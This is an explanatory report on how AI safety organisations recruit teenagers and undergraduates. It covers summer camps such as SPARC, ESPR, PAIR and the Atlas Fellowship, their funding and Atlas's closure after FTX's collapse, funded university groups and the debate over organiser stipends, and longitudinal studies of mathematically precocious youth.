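| PAIR (Program on AI and Reasoning) | 16–21 | Ten days in Britain; about 30 students and a dozen staff | Active; 22 August to 1 September |
| ASPR (Asian Spring Program on Rationality) | 16–19 | English-language camp in Taiwan; about ten days in 2024 | Not running; last held in February 2025 |
| WARP (Wandering Applied Rationality Program) | 16–19 | About ten days; joint venture with SPARC, meant to alternate between Europe and the United States | Not among FABRIC's 2025 or 2026 events; FABRIC's last listed camp was in Oxford in 2024 |

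PAIR is the most technical of them. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, applicants should be able to program a binary search (a fast way to find an item in a sorted list) from scratch, though a motivated student can learn enough in days. Students spend mornings in classes such as information theory and "Loss Landscapes" (how a model's errors vary with its internal settings), then work on projects or join activities. PAIR's *Curriculum* combines the study of transformers, the design behind most language models, with theories of how human brains predict what they will perceive. It also covers some of the "ethical and safety aspects" of relations between AI and people. The organisers hope students will leave better able to follow current research and think of their own research questions.

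Several instructors have worked on safety. PAIR's listed instructors include Kulveit, who directed the first two camps, and Neel Nanda, a guest instructor who studies the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind. The 2026 directors are Mihály Barasz, a former Google engineer who once got a perfect score at the IMO, and David František Wagner, who trained as a teacher and designs games.

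FABRIC's programme has shrunk, with four camps listed for 2024, three for 2025 and two for 2026. This followed Open Philanthropy's exit grant in 2024, which was meant to cover about a year of operations. The loss of that income is the obvious explanation, although FABRIC has not given one. It told applicants for 2026 that the bar for entry had risen. Taiwan was FABRIC's first attempt in Asia, and its *ASPR & WARP* acknowledges that the organisers were still building a network there to find students.

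### What the camps cost

SPARC's current budget is $100,000 to $150,000, or $3,300 to $5,000 per student. Over about 11 days, that is roughly $300 to $450 per student per day. In 2015, the budget was around $3,000 per student for a two-week camp.

These figures probably leave out much of the cost of teaching. Several of the volunteers who taught at SPARC in 2016 were researchers who could have earned a good deal elsewhere. The 2026 staff include employees of the AI interpretability company Goodfire and the trading firm Hudson River Trading. If they also teach for little or no pay, the true cost of a place is well above $5,000.

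Open Philanthropy's grants to the two organisations were of very different sizes. The approximate dates below rest on ESPR's history of itself.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, through CFAR | 2016 | $304,000 | Two years |
| SPARC, through CFAR | 2018 | $560,000 | Two years |
| SPARC, through CFAR | 2022 | $700,000 | Two years |
| SPARC | 2024 | $180,000 | Exit grant |
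| ESPR, through CFAR | 2017 | $340,000 | Two years |
| ESPR | About 2019 | $510,000 | Two years |
| ESPR | About 2022 | $4,715,000 | Camps and a residency for alumni in London |
| FABRIC | 2023 or 2024 | $1,436,000 | Two years |
| FABRIC | 2023 or 2024 | $500,000 | Two years of free camps |
| FABRIC | 2024 | $582,000 | Exit grant, about one year |

SPARC's four grants total $1.74 million. The first gave it financial reserves, which it had lacked. Open Philanthropy's main concern was that CFAR, whose management it had doubts about, would supervise the new logistics manager. SPARC has since become a separate nonprofit. The 2022 grant came to $350,000 a year, more than twice what the camp now costs, so some of it presumably paid for things other than the ten-day camp. In 2026, the $120,000 from trading firms would cover all of SPARC's lower cost estimate and 80% of its higher one.

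ESPR and FABRIC received $8.08 million, most of it in the single $4.7 million grant that Open Philanthropy made when its spending was near its height. That is about $20,000 for each of their almost 400 alumni. The same calculation for SPARC gives about $6,500, assuming 30 students at each of the nine camps from 2016 to 2024. The comparison is unfair to FABRIC in some ways, because its money also paid for the London residency and for starting new camps, and it usually covers PAIR students' travel in full. But at SPARC's present prices, the largest ESPR grant alone could have paid for more than 900 places for gifted teenagers at SPARC.

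## Why did the Atlas Fellowship open and close within two years?

The Atlas Fellowship, which offered teenagers far more money than SPARC or ESPR had, lasted 19 months. Its founders announced it in April 2022, and in November 2023 one of them, Jonas Vollmer, told fellows, parents and supporters that it was closing. He gave three reasons in Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023): funders were unlikely to pay for the expansion he had planned, the programme had achieved less than he had hoped, and he and other staff wanted to work on AI safety themselves. The collapse of FTX probably explains the first reason, but not the whole decision.

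### The 2022 offer

Vollmer and two co-founders promised about 100 students a $50,000 scholarship each and a free summer programme in California. These fellows could also apply to a $1 million fund for their own projects, and another 500 finalists would get $1,000 and five books. Open Philanthropy and FTX's Future Fund committed $5 million each.

The money was called a scholarship, but winners could spend it on travel, textbooks, technology or living costs during an unpaid internship as well as on tuition. Once they turned 18, they could request some of it each year or take it all as a lump sum. When critics complained that the money had no conditions attached, a co-founder answered that it was for educational purposes only. Readers replied that nobody seemed to check how winners spent a lump sum.

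The founders were in a hurry. They first gave applicants until 10 April, about a week after the announcement, then extended the deadline to 17 April. The first students were due in Berkeley eight weeks later, on 12 June. Atlas Fellowship (2022) gave friends and partners ready-made messages to post and offered $500 to anyone who nominated a successful student who had not already applied. With 100 fellows, these prizes could cost at most $50,000, or 1% of the main scholarships. One reader feared that people would write glowing references for weak candidates to win the $500. The organisers explained that they used nominations only to find students, not to decide whom to admit.

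### What the application tested

Applicants went through three stages: a short written form that took less than an hour, a longer one that took three to five hours, and an interview for those who did well. The 2023 process was almost the same. Neither year's application required the kind of polished personal essay that American colleges ask for. The organisers wanted "fresh and weird arguments", analytical thinking and solutions to puzzles.

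The Atlas Fellowship put its first puzzle on its website. Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius do not, and nobody knows about Carmen. Is anyone who has the gene analysing someone who doesn't? The answer is yes, whether or not Carmen has the gene. If she has it, she is analysing Darius, who lacks it. If she doesn't, Brett, who has it, is analysing her. Solving the puzzle requires the patience to work through both cases but no advanced mathematics.

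Later questions had no single right answer. In one, applicants had to say whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy the taste of human food or the sound of human music. A fellow who replied to a critical post on the EA Forum said that applicants in 2022 also had to analyse an essay on AI risk and write a counterargument. The fellow thought this was useful in itself, because the chance of winning $50,000 gave able students a strong reason to study the argument carefully. If so, Atlas introduced many more teenagers to AI risk through its application than through its summer programme.

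The organisers looked for intellectual ability, agency, curiosity and "an affinity for truth", by which they meant seeking out opposing ideas and changing one's mind when the evidence justified it. A promising applicant would usually have at least three of these four traits. Evidence of ability could include an olympiad medal, original research or a score of at least 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT, an American university admissions test. Atlas also encouraged applicants who had never had the chance to earn such distinctions, and told them to try the puzzles. Atlas didn't publish a breakdown of fellows by family income or schooling, so it is unclear how far this widened the intake.

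Lumiere Education, a company that sells research programmes to school pupils, reports that Atlas chose 128 fellows from more than 7,000 applicants in 2022. Atlas's own count was 111, and Lumiere doesn't explain the difference. Either count gives an acceptance rate below 2%.

### The first summer and the argument over $50,000

Atlas ran five 11-day programmes in 2022 for those 111 fellows, who came from 18 countries. The programmes averaged about 22 students, slightly fewer than a typical SPARC camp. One fellow recalled looking for arbitrages (price differences that allow a safe profit) in prediction markets, trying out AI models, arguing about everyone's strangest beliefs and playing laser tag. Apart from the money, the experience seems to have been much like SPARC's.

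In February 2023, the rejected applicant who estimated Atlas's cost per fellow asked on the EA Forum why the scholarships had to be so large. SPARC and ESPR already attracted outstanding students without paying them. The critic suspected that offering fellows $5,000 to spend as they liked would have drawn just as many good applicants.

Several fellows defended the scholarships. One said Vollmer had polled fellows on whether a scholarship covering the full cost of university would benefit them. Of the 50 to 60 who answered, 36 said it would help their careers or reduce their loans. Seven said their parents were already paying for everything, and nine already had full scholarships. The critic objected that students had an obvious reason to say yes if they thought they might get more money. Another fellow, whose family could afford university, valued the money because it could pay for a year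 of work abroad that their parents probably wouldn't fund. Many fellows had so far spent little or nothing.

These replies make a fair case that the money was useful to many recipients, but they don't show that Atlas needed to offer so much to find them, or that the money would lead to more work on AI safety. A fellow who later worked for Atlas as a junior counsellor argued that exposing some 60 future computer scientists and mathematicians to AI risk would be worthwhile, since there were fewer than 500 full-time alignment researchers. The fellow conceded that it would take perhaps five to ten years to find out how many became researchers.

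Atlas's co-founder chose not to answer the post because it had leaked documents and made accusations against a student. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson answered only a question about how the foundation had handled the grant, so neither organisation explained in that discussion why it chose $50,000.

### The cheaper second year

By then, Atlas had lost the Future Fund, one of its two original funders. The fund had launched in February 2022, hoping to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By June, it had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments (American Bankruptcy Institute, 2023). On 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably not honour its commitments.

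Open Philanthropy gave Atlas $1.8 million in December 2022 and another $2 million in April 2023. The two grants totaled less than the Future Fund's original $5 million.

For 2023, Atlas cut the scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000 and put more emphasis on AI. It offered up to 100 places but scheduled only two programmes, in July and August, for 20 to 30 students each. It would add two more, in November and December, if enough strong candidates applied.

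The table shows the estimated maximum scholarship cost under each design. It excludes teaching, travel, accommodation, staff and the project fund. The figures for the smaller 2022 awards come from the critic's post.

| | 2022 design | 2023 design |
|---|---|---|
| Main scholarships | 100 × $50,000 = $5 million | 100 × $10,000 = $1 million |
| Smaller scholarships | 20 × $12,000 = $240,000 | None advertised |
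| Finalists' prizes | 500 × $1,000 = $500,000 | 100 × $1,000 = $100,000 |
| **Estimated total** | **$5.74 million** | **$1.1 million** |

The new design therefore cut the maximum cost by about $4.6 million, close to what the Future Fund had committed. Losing that funder is the obvious explanation for the smaller scholarships, though the organisers may also have decided that $50,000 was more than they needed to offer.

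The cut could have helped settle the argument with the critic. If the 2023 applicants were as numerous and able as the first year's, Atlas had not needed most of the first year's scholarship money to attract applicants. Atlas does not appear to have published a comparison of the two groups.

### The three reasons for closing

Vollmer had hoped to teach hundreds of students a year, but no longer expected anyone to fund that. Teaching 300 students, each with a $10,000 scholarship, would have cost roughly $7 million to $10 million a year, while Open Philanthropy's last two grants totalled $3.8 million. The cost estimate assumes $13,000 to $23,000 per student for the programme itself, which is what remains of the critic's estimate of $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow after subtracting about $67,000 for scholarships, prizes and the project fund.

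The funding problem explains why Atlas couldn't grow, but a smaller Atlas was still possible. SPARC has survived on far less, and Open Philanthropy had given Atlas $2 million only seven months before it closed. The funding problem is also weak evidence about whether recruiting teenagers works, because funders can withdraw from a good programme when they have less to spend.

His second reason is more relevant to that question. Vollmer wrote that Atlas had helped talented young people pursue ambitious projects, but "to a lesser degree than I initially hoped". Founders rarely volunteer such disappointment, so this admission is more credible than the praise elsewhere in the letter. But it is hard to interpret without knowing what he had hoped for, because a programme could fall well short of a very ambitious target and still be worth its cost.

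Vollmer mentioned a "thorough evaluation of our program impacts", but no full evaluation appears to be public. Any evaluation in 2023 would have come too early to measure careers, because even the first fellows had left Atlas only about 17 months before, and many were still at school or had just started university. The staff could judge whether students had started projects or learned to reason better, but could only guess how many would eventually work on AI safety.

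The third reason was that AI was advancing quickly, and Vollmer and other staff thought they could do more good by helping to make it safe than by continuing to run Atlas. This fits the argument that recruiting teenagers loses value as timelines shorten. The staff knew the programme better than any outsider and had good reason to believe in it, so their decision is some evidence against it. But they were comparing Atlas with their own best alternatives, and someone with less to offer AI safety directly might reasonably have preferred to stay and teach.

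These last two reasons probably explain why Atlas closed instead of shrinking. Even with little prospect of growth, the founders might have continued with 50 students a year if the programme had exceeded their hopes, or kept trying to improve it if they had seen nothing more urgent to do.

### Whether FTX's estate recovered the money

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was collecting money to repay the exchange's creditors, recovered money that FTX had given for Atlas from Effective Ventures, the charity that had received it and the parent body of several effective altruism projects. *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* (Cameron, 2023) reported that FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve a $22.5 million settlement with Effective Ventures' American branch in the month Atlas closed. A reader of the court filing found that about $2.5 million of that sum had been for Atlas.

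That is half of what the Future Fund had committed. The fund may have paid only the first half before it collapsed, although the EA Forum's entry on Atlas lists the whole $5 million as received by July 2022. Alternatively, the rest may have reached Atlas by another route.

The settlement probably didn't force Atlas to close. According to Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, its American and British branches paid the estate a total of $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX in 2022. They used money that FTX had given them or that other donors had agreed to put towards the settlement. Atlas therefore shouldn't have had to pay the $2.5 million out of its remaining budget, and Vollmer didn't mention the settlement in his letter.

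Fellows who had received scholarships were also unlikely to be sued. The court filing stated that suing the many smaller recipients to whom Effective Ventures had passed on money was not worth the cost. The deadline for new claims against FTX's grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, and the estate does not seem to have extended it.

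In May 2024, FTX's estate sued the Center for Applied Rationality, SPARC's former sponsor, and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, for about $5 million. This claim is easy to confuse with the Atlas grant, but it is separate, and PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) does not list Atlas as a defendant. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, said that about $4 million of the disputed money was grants, spent mostly on Lightcone's offices, LessWrong and another forum for alignment research. The other $1 million was a deposit connected with the purchase of a property, which Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue* identifies as the Rose Garden Inn.

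### What FTX's collapse changed for other camps

Among the summer programmes, Atlas suffered the clearest direct loss. SPARC and ESPR, which depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, kept running. But the collapse removed a very large potential funder, so the camps had fewer other funders to approach when Open Philanthropy withdrew in 2024.

The Future Fund's money had also made much larger programmes seem realistic. Atlas taught 111 students in its first year, while SPARC, ESPR and PAIR together had room for roughly 90 in 2026, assuming about 30 at each camp.

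## How do funded university groups bring undergraduates in?

University groups reach many more students than the summer camps do and are much less selective. In autumn 2022, the groups at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) enrolled about 130 people in an introductory course, more than the Atlas Fellowship taught in its best-funded summer. Groups hope that some newcomers will go on to a harder course, then a mentored research project, and eventually a research programme or job outside the university, though most newcomers drop out along the way.

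### The first email

Students usually hear about a group from an email, a friend or a stall at a club fair. The Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment grew out of a single group of about 15 students who read papers together once a week. According to their organisers' *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment*, they advertised on the course sites and mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, and asked well-connected members to message their friends, including problem-set partners. They presented alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem that was also extremely important. The organisers thought this worked better than appealing to altruism, but they did not report comparing the two.

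At Stanford, Gabriel Mukobi wrote a more dramatic email that September. He told student mailing lists that AI sharing human values could mean a world without disease or poverty, while failure could bring "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", according to a Washington Post report carried by the Anchorage Daily News in 2023. He was advertising a student-led seminar for course credit and offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a 30-minute introduction. He didn't mention effective altruism, although he had earlier joined Stanford's effective altruism club.

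Mukobi had announced the group with a drawing of a tree. The soil represented a broad set of students, and he would "funnel" the most promising of them up the trunk. To protect the group's reputation, he also planned not to approach AI professors who did not share its concerns. This plan had a serious drawback, because the group wanted its members to do research and professors are the obvious people to supervise them.

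Recruiting has since become more routine. In August 2026, the Virginia AI Security Initiative, at the University of Virginia, offered dinner at an interest meeting and gave students until 6 September to apply for introductory fellowships in AI safety and AI policy.

### The introductory fellowship

The Harvard and MIT groups adapted a reading course by Richard Ngo, a researcher then at OpenAI. The original had seven weekly 90-minute meetings, with the reading done beforehand. The organisers extended it to ten two-hour meetings, provided food, and had everyone read during the meeting. Total meeting time rose from 10.5 hours to 20, but participants had no homework and discussed texts they had just read. When a reading went badly with the groups that met early in the week, the organisers tried to replace it before the later groups met.

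More than 230 people applied, and about 130 joined 13 groups. Some were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers. When the organisers wrote their account near the end of the semester, about 60 of the 130 (46%) were still attending. MIT lost significantly more people than Harvard. The organisers suspected the causes were MIT's later start, its lack of an office, and the smaller number of friends who had joined together. MIT students may also have disliked reading groups. Poor teaching is a less likely explanation, because all the facilitators had some experience of AI safety research.

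The order of the material may have made things worse. Many participants liked the recent interpretability research best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. The organisers decided to move technical work earlier, which is a sensible experiment. But only the people who stayed could name those weeks as their favourite, so the organisers could not know whether the same material would have persuaded the others to stay.

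A course that keeps technically minded students interested may do little to persuade them that AI risk is urgent. Students in a new group at the University of Southern California preferred coding exercises and published machine learning papers to conceptual discussions, but many members remained unconvinced that advanced AI threatened human survival, so an organiser planned to add more conceptual material.

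At Stanford, about 100 students had completed introductory or intermediate discussions by mid-2023. Georgia Tech's group, the AI Safety Initiative, runs a shorter fellowship of six weekly meetings. In 2024–25 it received more than 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students. Its organisers estimated that over 90% of their active members had come through the fellowship, but that fewer than 20% of fellows became active members.

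Ishan Khire, whom Georgia Tech profiled in a 2026 news story about the group, attended a general meeting as a first-year computer science student and then enrolled in the fellowship. He valued having other people to discuss the subject with and to hold him accountable for the reading.

### Harder courses and too few mentors

Students who finish an introductory fellowship need something else to do, and the early groups were often slow to provide it. Harvard's members met weekly to read new research, often a paper released in the previous week or two. MIT started a reading group on the science of deep learning, which had about eight active participants. It helped experienced members find research ideas but, contrary to the organisers' hopes, didn't bring in many new people. The two groups planned a January 2023 engineering bootcamp for students with little machine learning experience.

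The organisers later decided they had spent too much effort on beginners. MIT held no advanced meetings until late in the semester, and the organisers thought this had kept a strong community from forming. They had better results from two retreats, which 85 people attended in total. Students met researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and several said afterwards they were more likely to pursue a career in the field.

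The research programme was harder to get right. Harvard and MIT paired 20 undergraduates and graduate students with mentors, but didn't launch the programme until late October, so most students did little research that semester. One organiser guessed that almost none had done research before, and thought the projects were mostly useful as training. The organiser had even told students that some projects were unlikely to help with alignment.

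The organisers expected to have many more capable beginners than mentors. When the organiser from Southern California asked whether to start a research programme without experienced supervisors, the organisers from Harvard and MIT suggested teaching machine learning skills instead, because a badly supervised project could frustrate students and put them off AI safety altogether.

Georgia Tech's group had the same shortage. Its organisers had long struggled to offer research to anyone but their most involved members, because no professor was actively interested in the subject. In 2025 they began recruiting faculty as mentors and having experienced student organisers manage the projects. More than 30 students answered their call for researchers that April, and six projects ran over the summer. The group also tried an engineering course based on ARENA, a training programme for alignment researchers,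 but only eight people joined, and attendance at its online meetings was a constant problem.

In the two years to April 2026, members of the Georgia Tech group published 13 papers at leading conferences. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student there, recruits many of his undergraduate researchers from the group and compares it to "a third lab". Khire found a faculty supervisor through people he met in the group, but he uses AI to predict protein structures. That is good training and may be valuable science, but it isn't obviously AI safety. Broadening the pool of mentors solves the mentor shortage partly by letting students work on whatever those mentors study.

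### Moving on from the group

The usual next step is an outside research programme. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), run by Kairos, is part-time and remote, so students can do it alongside their classes. Kairos counted 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025. SPAR received 6,000 applications for a later round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expected to accept "well over 500". SPAR will probably reject about nine in ten applicants, so a student's first project at university may matter more than it used to.

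A full-time programme is harder to combine with a degree. The mentoring programme MATS scheduled a ten-week fellowship from late September to early December 2026. This overlaps with the American autumn semester, so most undergraduates would have to take time off to attend. Fellows receive $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. Students can also go straight into a job, and Georgia Tech lists former members at Anthropic, METR and the UK AI Security Institute.

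### How organisers came to be paid

At Harvard and MIT, more than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked almost full-time. In 2022, Open Philanthropy launched the University Group Organizer Fellowship, which paid student organisers for their time and covered their groups' expenses. It replaced a similar programme at the Centre for Effective Altruism but was open to a wider range of groups, including those about AI safety, forecasting and rationality.

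Bergal and Zabel, who worked on the fellowship at Open Philanthropy, explained the change in a 2022 post. Most people working on these problems had become interested through the philosophy of effective altruism, so they naturally recruited others the same way. But anyone can see that human extinction would be terrible, and a student who would never join an effective altruism club might still want to prevent it.

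By then, the foundation had offered money to 47 (60%) of the first 78 organisers it evaluated. It looked above all for people who were open-minded, understood their subject and cared about the group, and gave less weight to ambition. Bergal thought an ambitious organiser who understood the subject poorly could do more harm than a less ambitious one, by misrepresenting it to more people.

Open Philanthropy at first advertised full-time rates of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for American undergraduates and $60,000 to $95,000 for other organisers, prorated for part-time work. The undergraduate range comes to about $22 to $38 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. Open Philanthropy later quoted $21 to $27 an hour for undergraduates organising part-time and $25 to $32 for others. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. An undergraduate working 15 hours a week for 30 weeks of term at the later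 rates would have earned roughly $9,500 to $12,200 a year.

In 2023, the Washington Post reported that undergraduate leaders received "as much as $80,000 a year", the top of the original range, with up to $100,000 more for their groups' expenses. An Open Philanthropy employee replied in the comments on the EA Forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups* that a student could get $80,000 by taking a gap year and organising full-time in an expensive city, but that most grants were far smaller. At the same hourly rate, a student working 15 hours a week in term would have earned about $17,300.

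The $100,000 for expenses may have come from Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, which offered that amount to the few recipients who worked with student groups. The organiser fellowship commonly gave groups $2,000 to $40,000 a year. The employee's example of a typical budget came to about $7,500: $3,000 for a retreat, $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, and $200 for digital services. From 2022 to April 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.9 million in grants to organisers of all kinds of groups, including those focused on effective altruism.

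The rules for undergraduates changed several times:

| From | Funder of most AI safety groups | Pay for US undergraduate organisers | Group expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $45,000–$80,000 a year full-time, reduced for part-time work | Commonly $2,000–$40,000 a year |
| By December 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $21–$27 an hour | Commonly $2,000–$40,000 a year |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | None for new applicants | Still covered |
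| Autumn 2025 | Kairos | None | $500 to start, then an agreed budget |

### The argument over stipends

Bergal and Zabel argued for paying organisers well because one good organiser might achieve a lot. Organisers had to master difficult subjects, mentor their peers and run large events while studying, and many could have done something more prestigious. The foundation had heard of promising people who lost interest or chose other work because the pay was low. Bergal and Zabel were confident that raising pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of average.

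Their example implies that a strong group is worth a lot. For one student working 15 hours a week over 30 weeks, the raise costs $6,750 a year. If it increases the chance of a strong group by 5 percentage points, each additional strong group costs $135,000 for that year. They thought an average group might have less than half as many strong members as a strong group, so the price could be reasonable if even a few of the extra members went on to important work. But the 5 points were hypothetical, and the foundation described the higher pay as an experiment.

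Open Philanthropy also saw a risk that funding would attract organisers who cared more about the money than the results. It could not easily check what an organiser had achieved, and someone with other motives might leave for a better offer or use the group for another purpose. It hoped to screen such people out.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy decided that the stipends' drawbacks outweighed their benefits. Rose (2024), in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, announced that undergraduate organisers who applied after 31 December 2024 would not be paid. Surveys of funded organisers had found that stipends substantially increased their motivation, their hours and their own estimates of how effective they were. Some could not have organised without the money. But organisers also reported that other students often disliked the stipends, or that they themselves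 were reluctant to mention them. Few student groups in other fields paid their undergraduate organisers. Rose called the decision difficult, but thought students who were already presenting unusual ideas shouldn't also have to defend their pay.

In 2022, Bergal and Zabel said that the foundation would rather explain an unconventional choice than abandon a good one "out of fear of social censure". They also expected AI safety groups to have less trouble than effective altruism groups, because people associate AI with well-paid technology jobs. The new rule still applied to both. After a correction in January 2025, graduate students kept their stipends because paying them was less unusual and their time was probably more valuable elsewhere.

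Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, objected in the comments on Rose's announcement. He argued that if paying organisers was cost-effective, stopping in order to look frugal wasted money. He added that organisers would have to tell newcomers that the group believed in effective spending but had made an exception because people found the payments strange. He thought spending more for the same result in order to appear thrifty involved "at least the hint of deception".

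Zach Stein-Perlman answered that this was circular. Open Philanthropy's principle was to do whatever had the best results overall, including the effects on its reputation, so if it believed that ending stipends had better results, it was following that principle. Habryka replied that the same reasoning could justify telling newcomers almost anything that made them act better. And the students whose reaction worried the foundation were the people an effective altruism group was supposed to teach about cost-effectiveness.

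Another commenter, David T, doubted that the stipends had been cost-effective. Paid organisers might do more than volunteers, but not enough to justify the cost. An organiser's main job is to attract people, and a stipend makes them worse at it if it puts newcomers off.

Stein-Perlman and David T have the stronger argument. Rose published the reasons for the change, including the evidence that stipends helped, so it is hard to see whom the foundation deceived. Habryka's complaint would be stronger if a group boasted about how thrifty its volunteers were while knowing that paid staff would have achieved the same results at a lower cost. The complaint also applies less to AI safety groups, since they don't claim that everything they do is the best use of money.

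Jason, another commenter, made the more practical objection that organising helps people get jobs in a competitive field, so ending the stipends favours students whose families can support them over those who need to earn money during term. He suggested paying organisers with financial need, at no more than the normal campus wage. That would be easier to defend to other students than $80,000 a year, and it would keep some organisers who would otherwise need another part-time job. Rose's announcement did not consider this option, which seems a better compromise than paying no undergraduates.

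### Kairos takes over

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy handed its funding of AI safety groups to Kairos, and the Pathfinder Fellowship replaced the organiser fellowship. Kairos promised to fund groups at about the same level as before. Most groups have no legal entity of their own, so organisers now pay for food and rooms using a card with a spending limit, instead of receiving a grant in their bank accounts.

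The bigger change is that Pathfinder gives each new organiser a mentor, who has usually run a group for at least a year. Open Philanthropy's fellowship offered money but no hands-on support, although the foundation referred organisers to others who provided it. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, the two talk for an hour a week for the first three weeks and less often after that. Experienced organisers can apply for group expenses alone. Undergraduate organisers no longer get the salary they could get from the main funder in 2022.

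According to Kairos, Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100 in 2026. Many undergraduates are evidently willing to organise without pay. But interest in AI safety also rose sharply over that period, and the totals leave out students who wanted to organise but couldn't afford to.

Kairos plans to expand further with the $50 million it raised in 2026. It is hiring a team for university groups. It also wants to fund regional organisers who would each serve several groups, and to let organisers spend time with groups elsewhere. Kairos once worried that students would take too long to become useful if advanced AI arrived soon. It now estimates that its most promising participants, roughly the top 30% of Pathfinder fellows, begin useful work in five to nine months, down from one to three years, but this is weak evidence about the average member.

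Georgia Tech's organisers had made the opposite choice in 2025. They planned to spend less time training new undergraduates and more on assembling capable research teams from across the university, partly because they expected powerful AI soon. Both decisions could be right if only the strongest students become useful within months, because Kairos can look for such students at dozens of universities, while a single group may find only a few each year.

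### Where the groups are

In 2023, the Washington Post counted AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe. By July 2026, 37 of the top 100 American universities had one, according to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a new project to start groups at the others. The project estimated that about 200,000 students attended top-30 universities that had no group.

Starting a group is easier than keeping it going. The initiative's 36 priority schools include New York University and the University of Southern California, which both had AI safety groups by 2023. If the list covers only schools without an active group, as the project's purpose suggests, those groups have since lapsed. Student clubs commonly face this risk because their founders graduate within a few years and someone else has to want to take over. Counts of new groups therefore overstate lasting growth unless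 they subtract the groups that close.

The initiative is a partnership with Kairos, which funds it. Its two leaders founded the groups at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Santa Barbara. They think many universities already have a student who could run a group but has never considered it or doesn't know that help exists. They ask people in the field to recommend such students, even unlikely candidates, and offer each a 20-minute call. The priority list includes large state universities such as Ohio State, small colleges such as Grinnell, and two historically Black institutions, Howard and Spelman.

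According to the leaders, two things deter potential founders. Founders have to speak in public and become known as "the AI safety person" on campus, usually without a partner. They also have to give up a lot of time, and the students best suited to founding a group tend to be busy already. Stipends used to pay for some of that time. The initiative is considering lending new groups experienced organisers, either its own staff or volunteers from other universities, who would do part of the work.

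## Does early mathematical talent predict later research achievement?

The case for recruiting teenagers depends on selectors being able to recognise some future researchers while they are still at school. People often confuse two measures of how well selectors do this: the share of top researchers who were stars at school, and the share of school stars who become top researchers. The second matters more for a camp, because the organisers meet their students at 16 and can't know how any of them will turn out.

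Suppose a contest picks 1,000 winners from a million pupils, and 50 of the million later become leading researchers. If 30 of those 50 were winners, then 60% of the leading researchers had won the contest, but only 3% of the winners became leading researchers. The contest is still very informative. Only 20 of the other 999,000 pupils became leading researchers, or about 0.002%, so a winner's chance was about 1,500 times as high. But a camp that admitted 30 winners at random could expect only about one future leading researcher.

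So few of the stars succeed because the base rate, or how common success is in the whole population, is low. There are only 50 places at the top, so at least 950 of the 1,000 stars must miss out, however well the contest identifies talent.

### Children who took the SAT at 12

Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 to find and develop talent for science and mathematics. Very able children all score near the top of ordinary school tests, so these tests can't tell them apart. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes how SMPY instead gave children the SAT at age 12 or 13, four or five years earlier than usual. Most of them had already scored in the top 3% on a school test. Few had formally studied algebra, so they had to reason their way through problems that older students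 would have practised in class.

The SAT separates children who would score about the same on a school test. According to Lubinski and Benbow, more than a third of the range of ability lies within the top 1%. They report that 30% of children who scored at least 500 on either the mathematical or the verbal part of the SAT later earned a doctorate, compared with 50% of those who scored at least 700.

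Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, compiled later results for three SMPY groups. The researchers counted doctorates when participants were in their early to mid-thirties. They counted other achievements when the groups' average ages were about 53, 48 and 38, so the ablest group, counted at 38, had the least time to accumulate them.

| Achievement | Top 1% | Top 0.5% | Top 0.01% |
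|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 24% | 31% | 44% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 21% | 32% | 24% |
| At least one National Science Foundation grant | 2.3% | 3.8% | 6% |
| At least one National Institutes of Health grant | 2.7% | 3% | 3% |
| At least one patent | 5.4% | 12.6% | 15% |

About 2% of American adults have a doctorate and about 1% have a patent, so all three groups did far better than the general population. The most able group led or tied on every measure except publications, where it trailed people ten years older.

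Counting doctorates overstates how many participants became researchers, because the count includes law and medical degrees. Vanderbilt University (2014) reported that 11.3% of the top 0.01% had tenure, a permanent academic post, at age 38. For a programme that wants researchers, this is probably a better guide than the 44% with doctorates. Despite its name, the study also covered verbal talent. Children could qualify through the verbal test alone, and many were stronger verbally than mathematically.

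The three groups also grew up at different times and in different places, which could explain some of the differences between them. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, a study led by Park, avoided much of this problem by comparing people with the same level of degree. It followed 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years. Among people whose highest degree was a bachelor's, and likewise among those with master's degrees and those with doctorates, people with higher SAT mathematics scores by age 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Early ability therefore seems to predict more than how long people stay at university.

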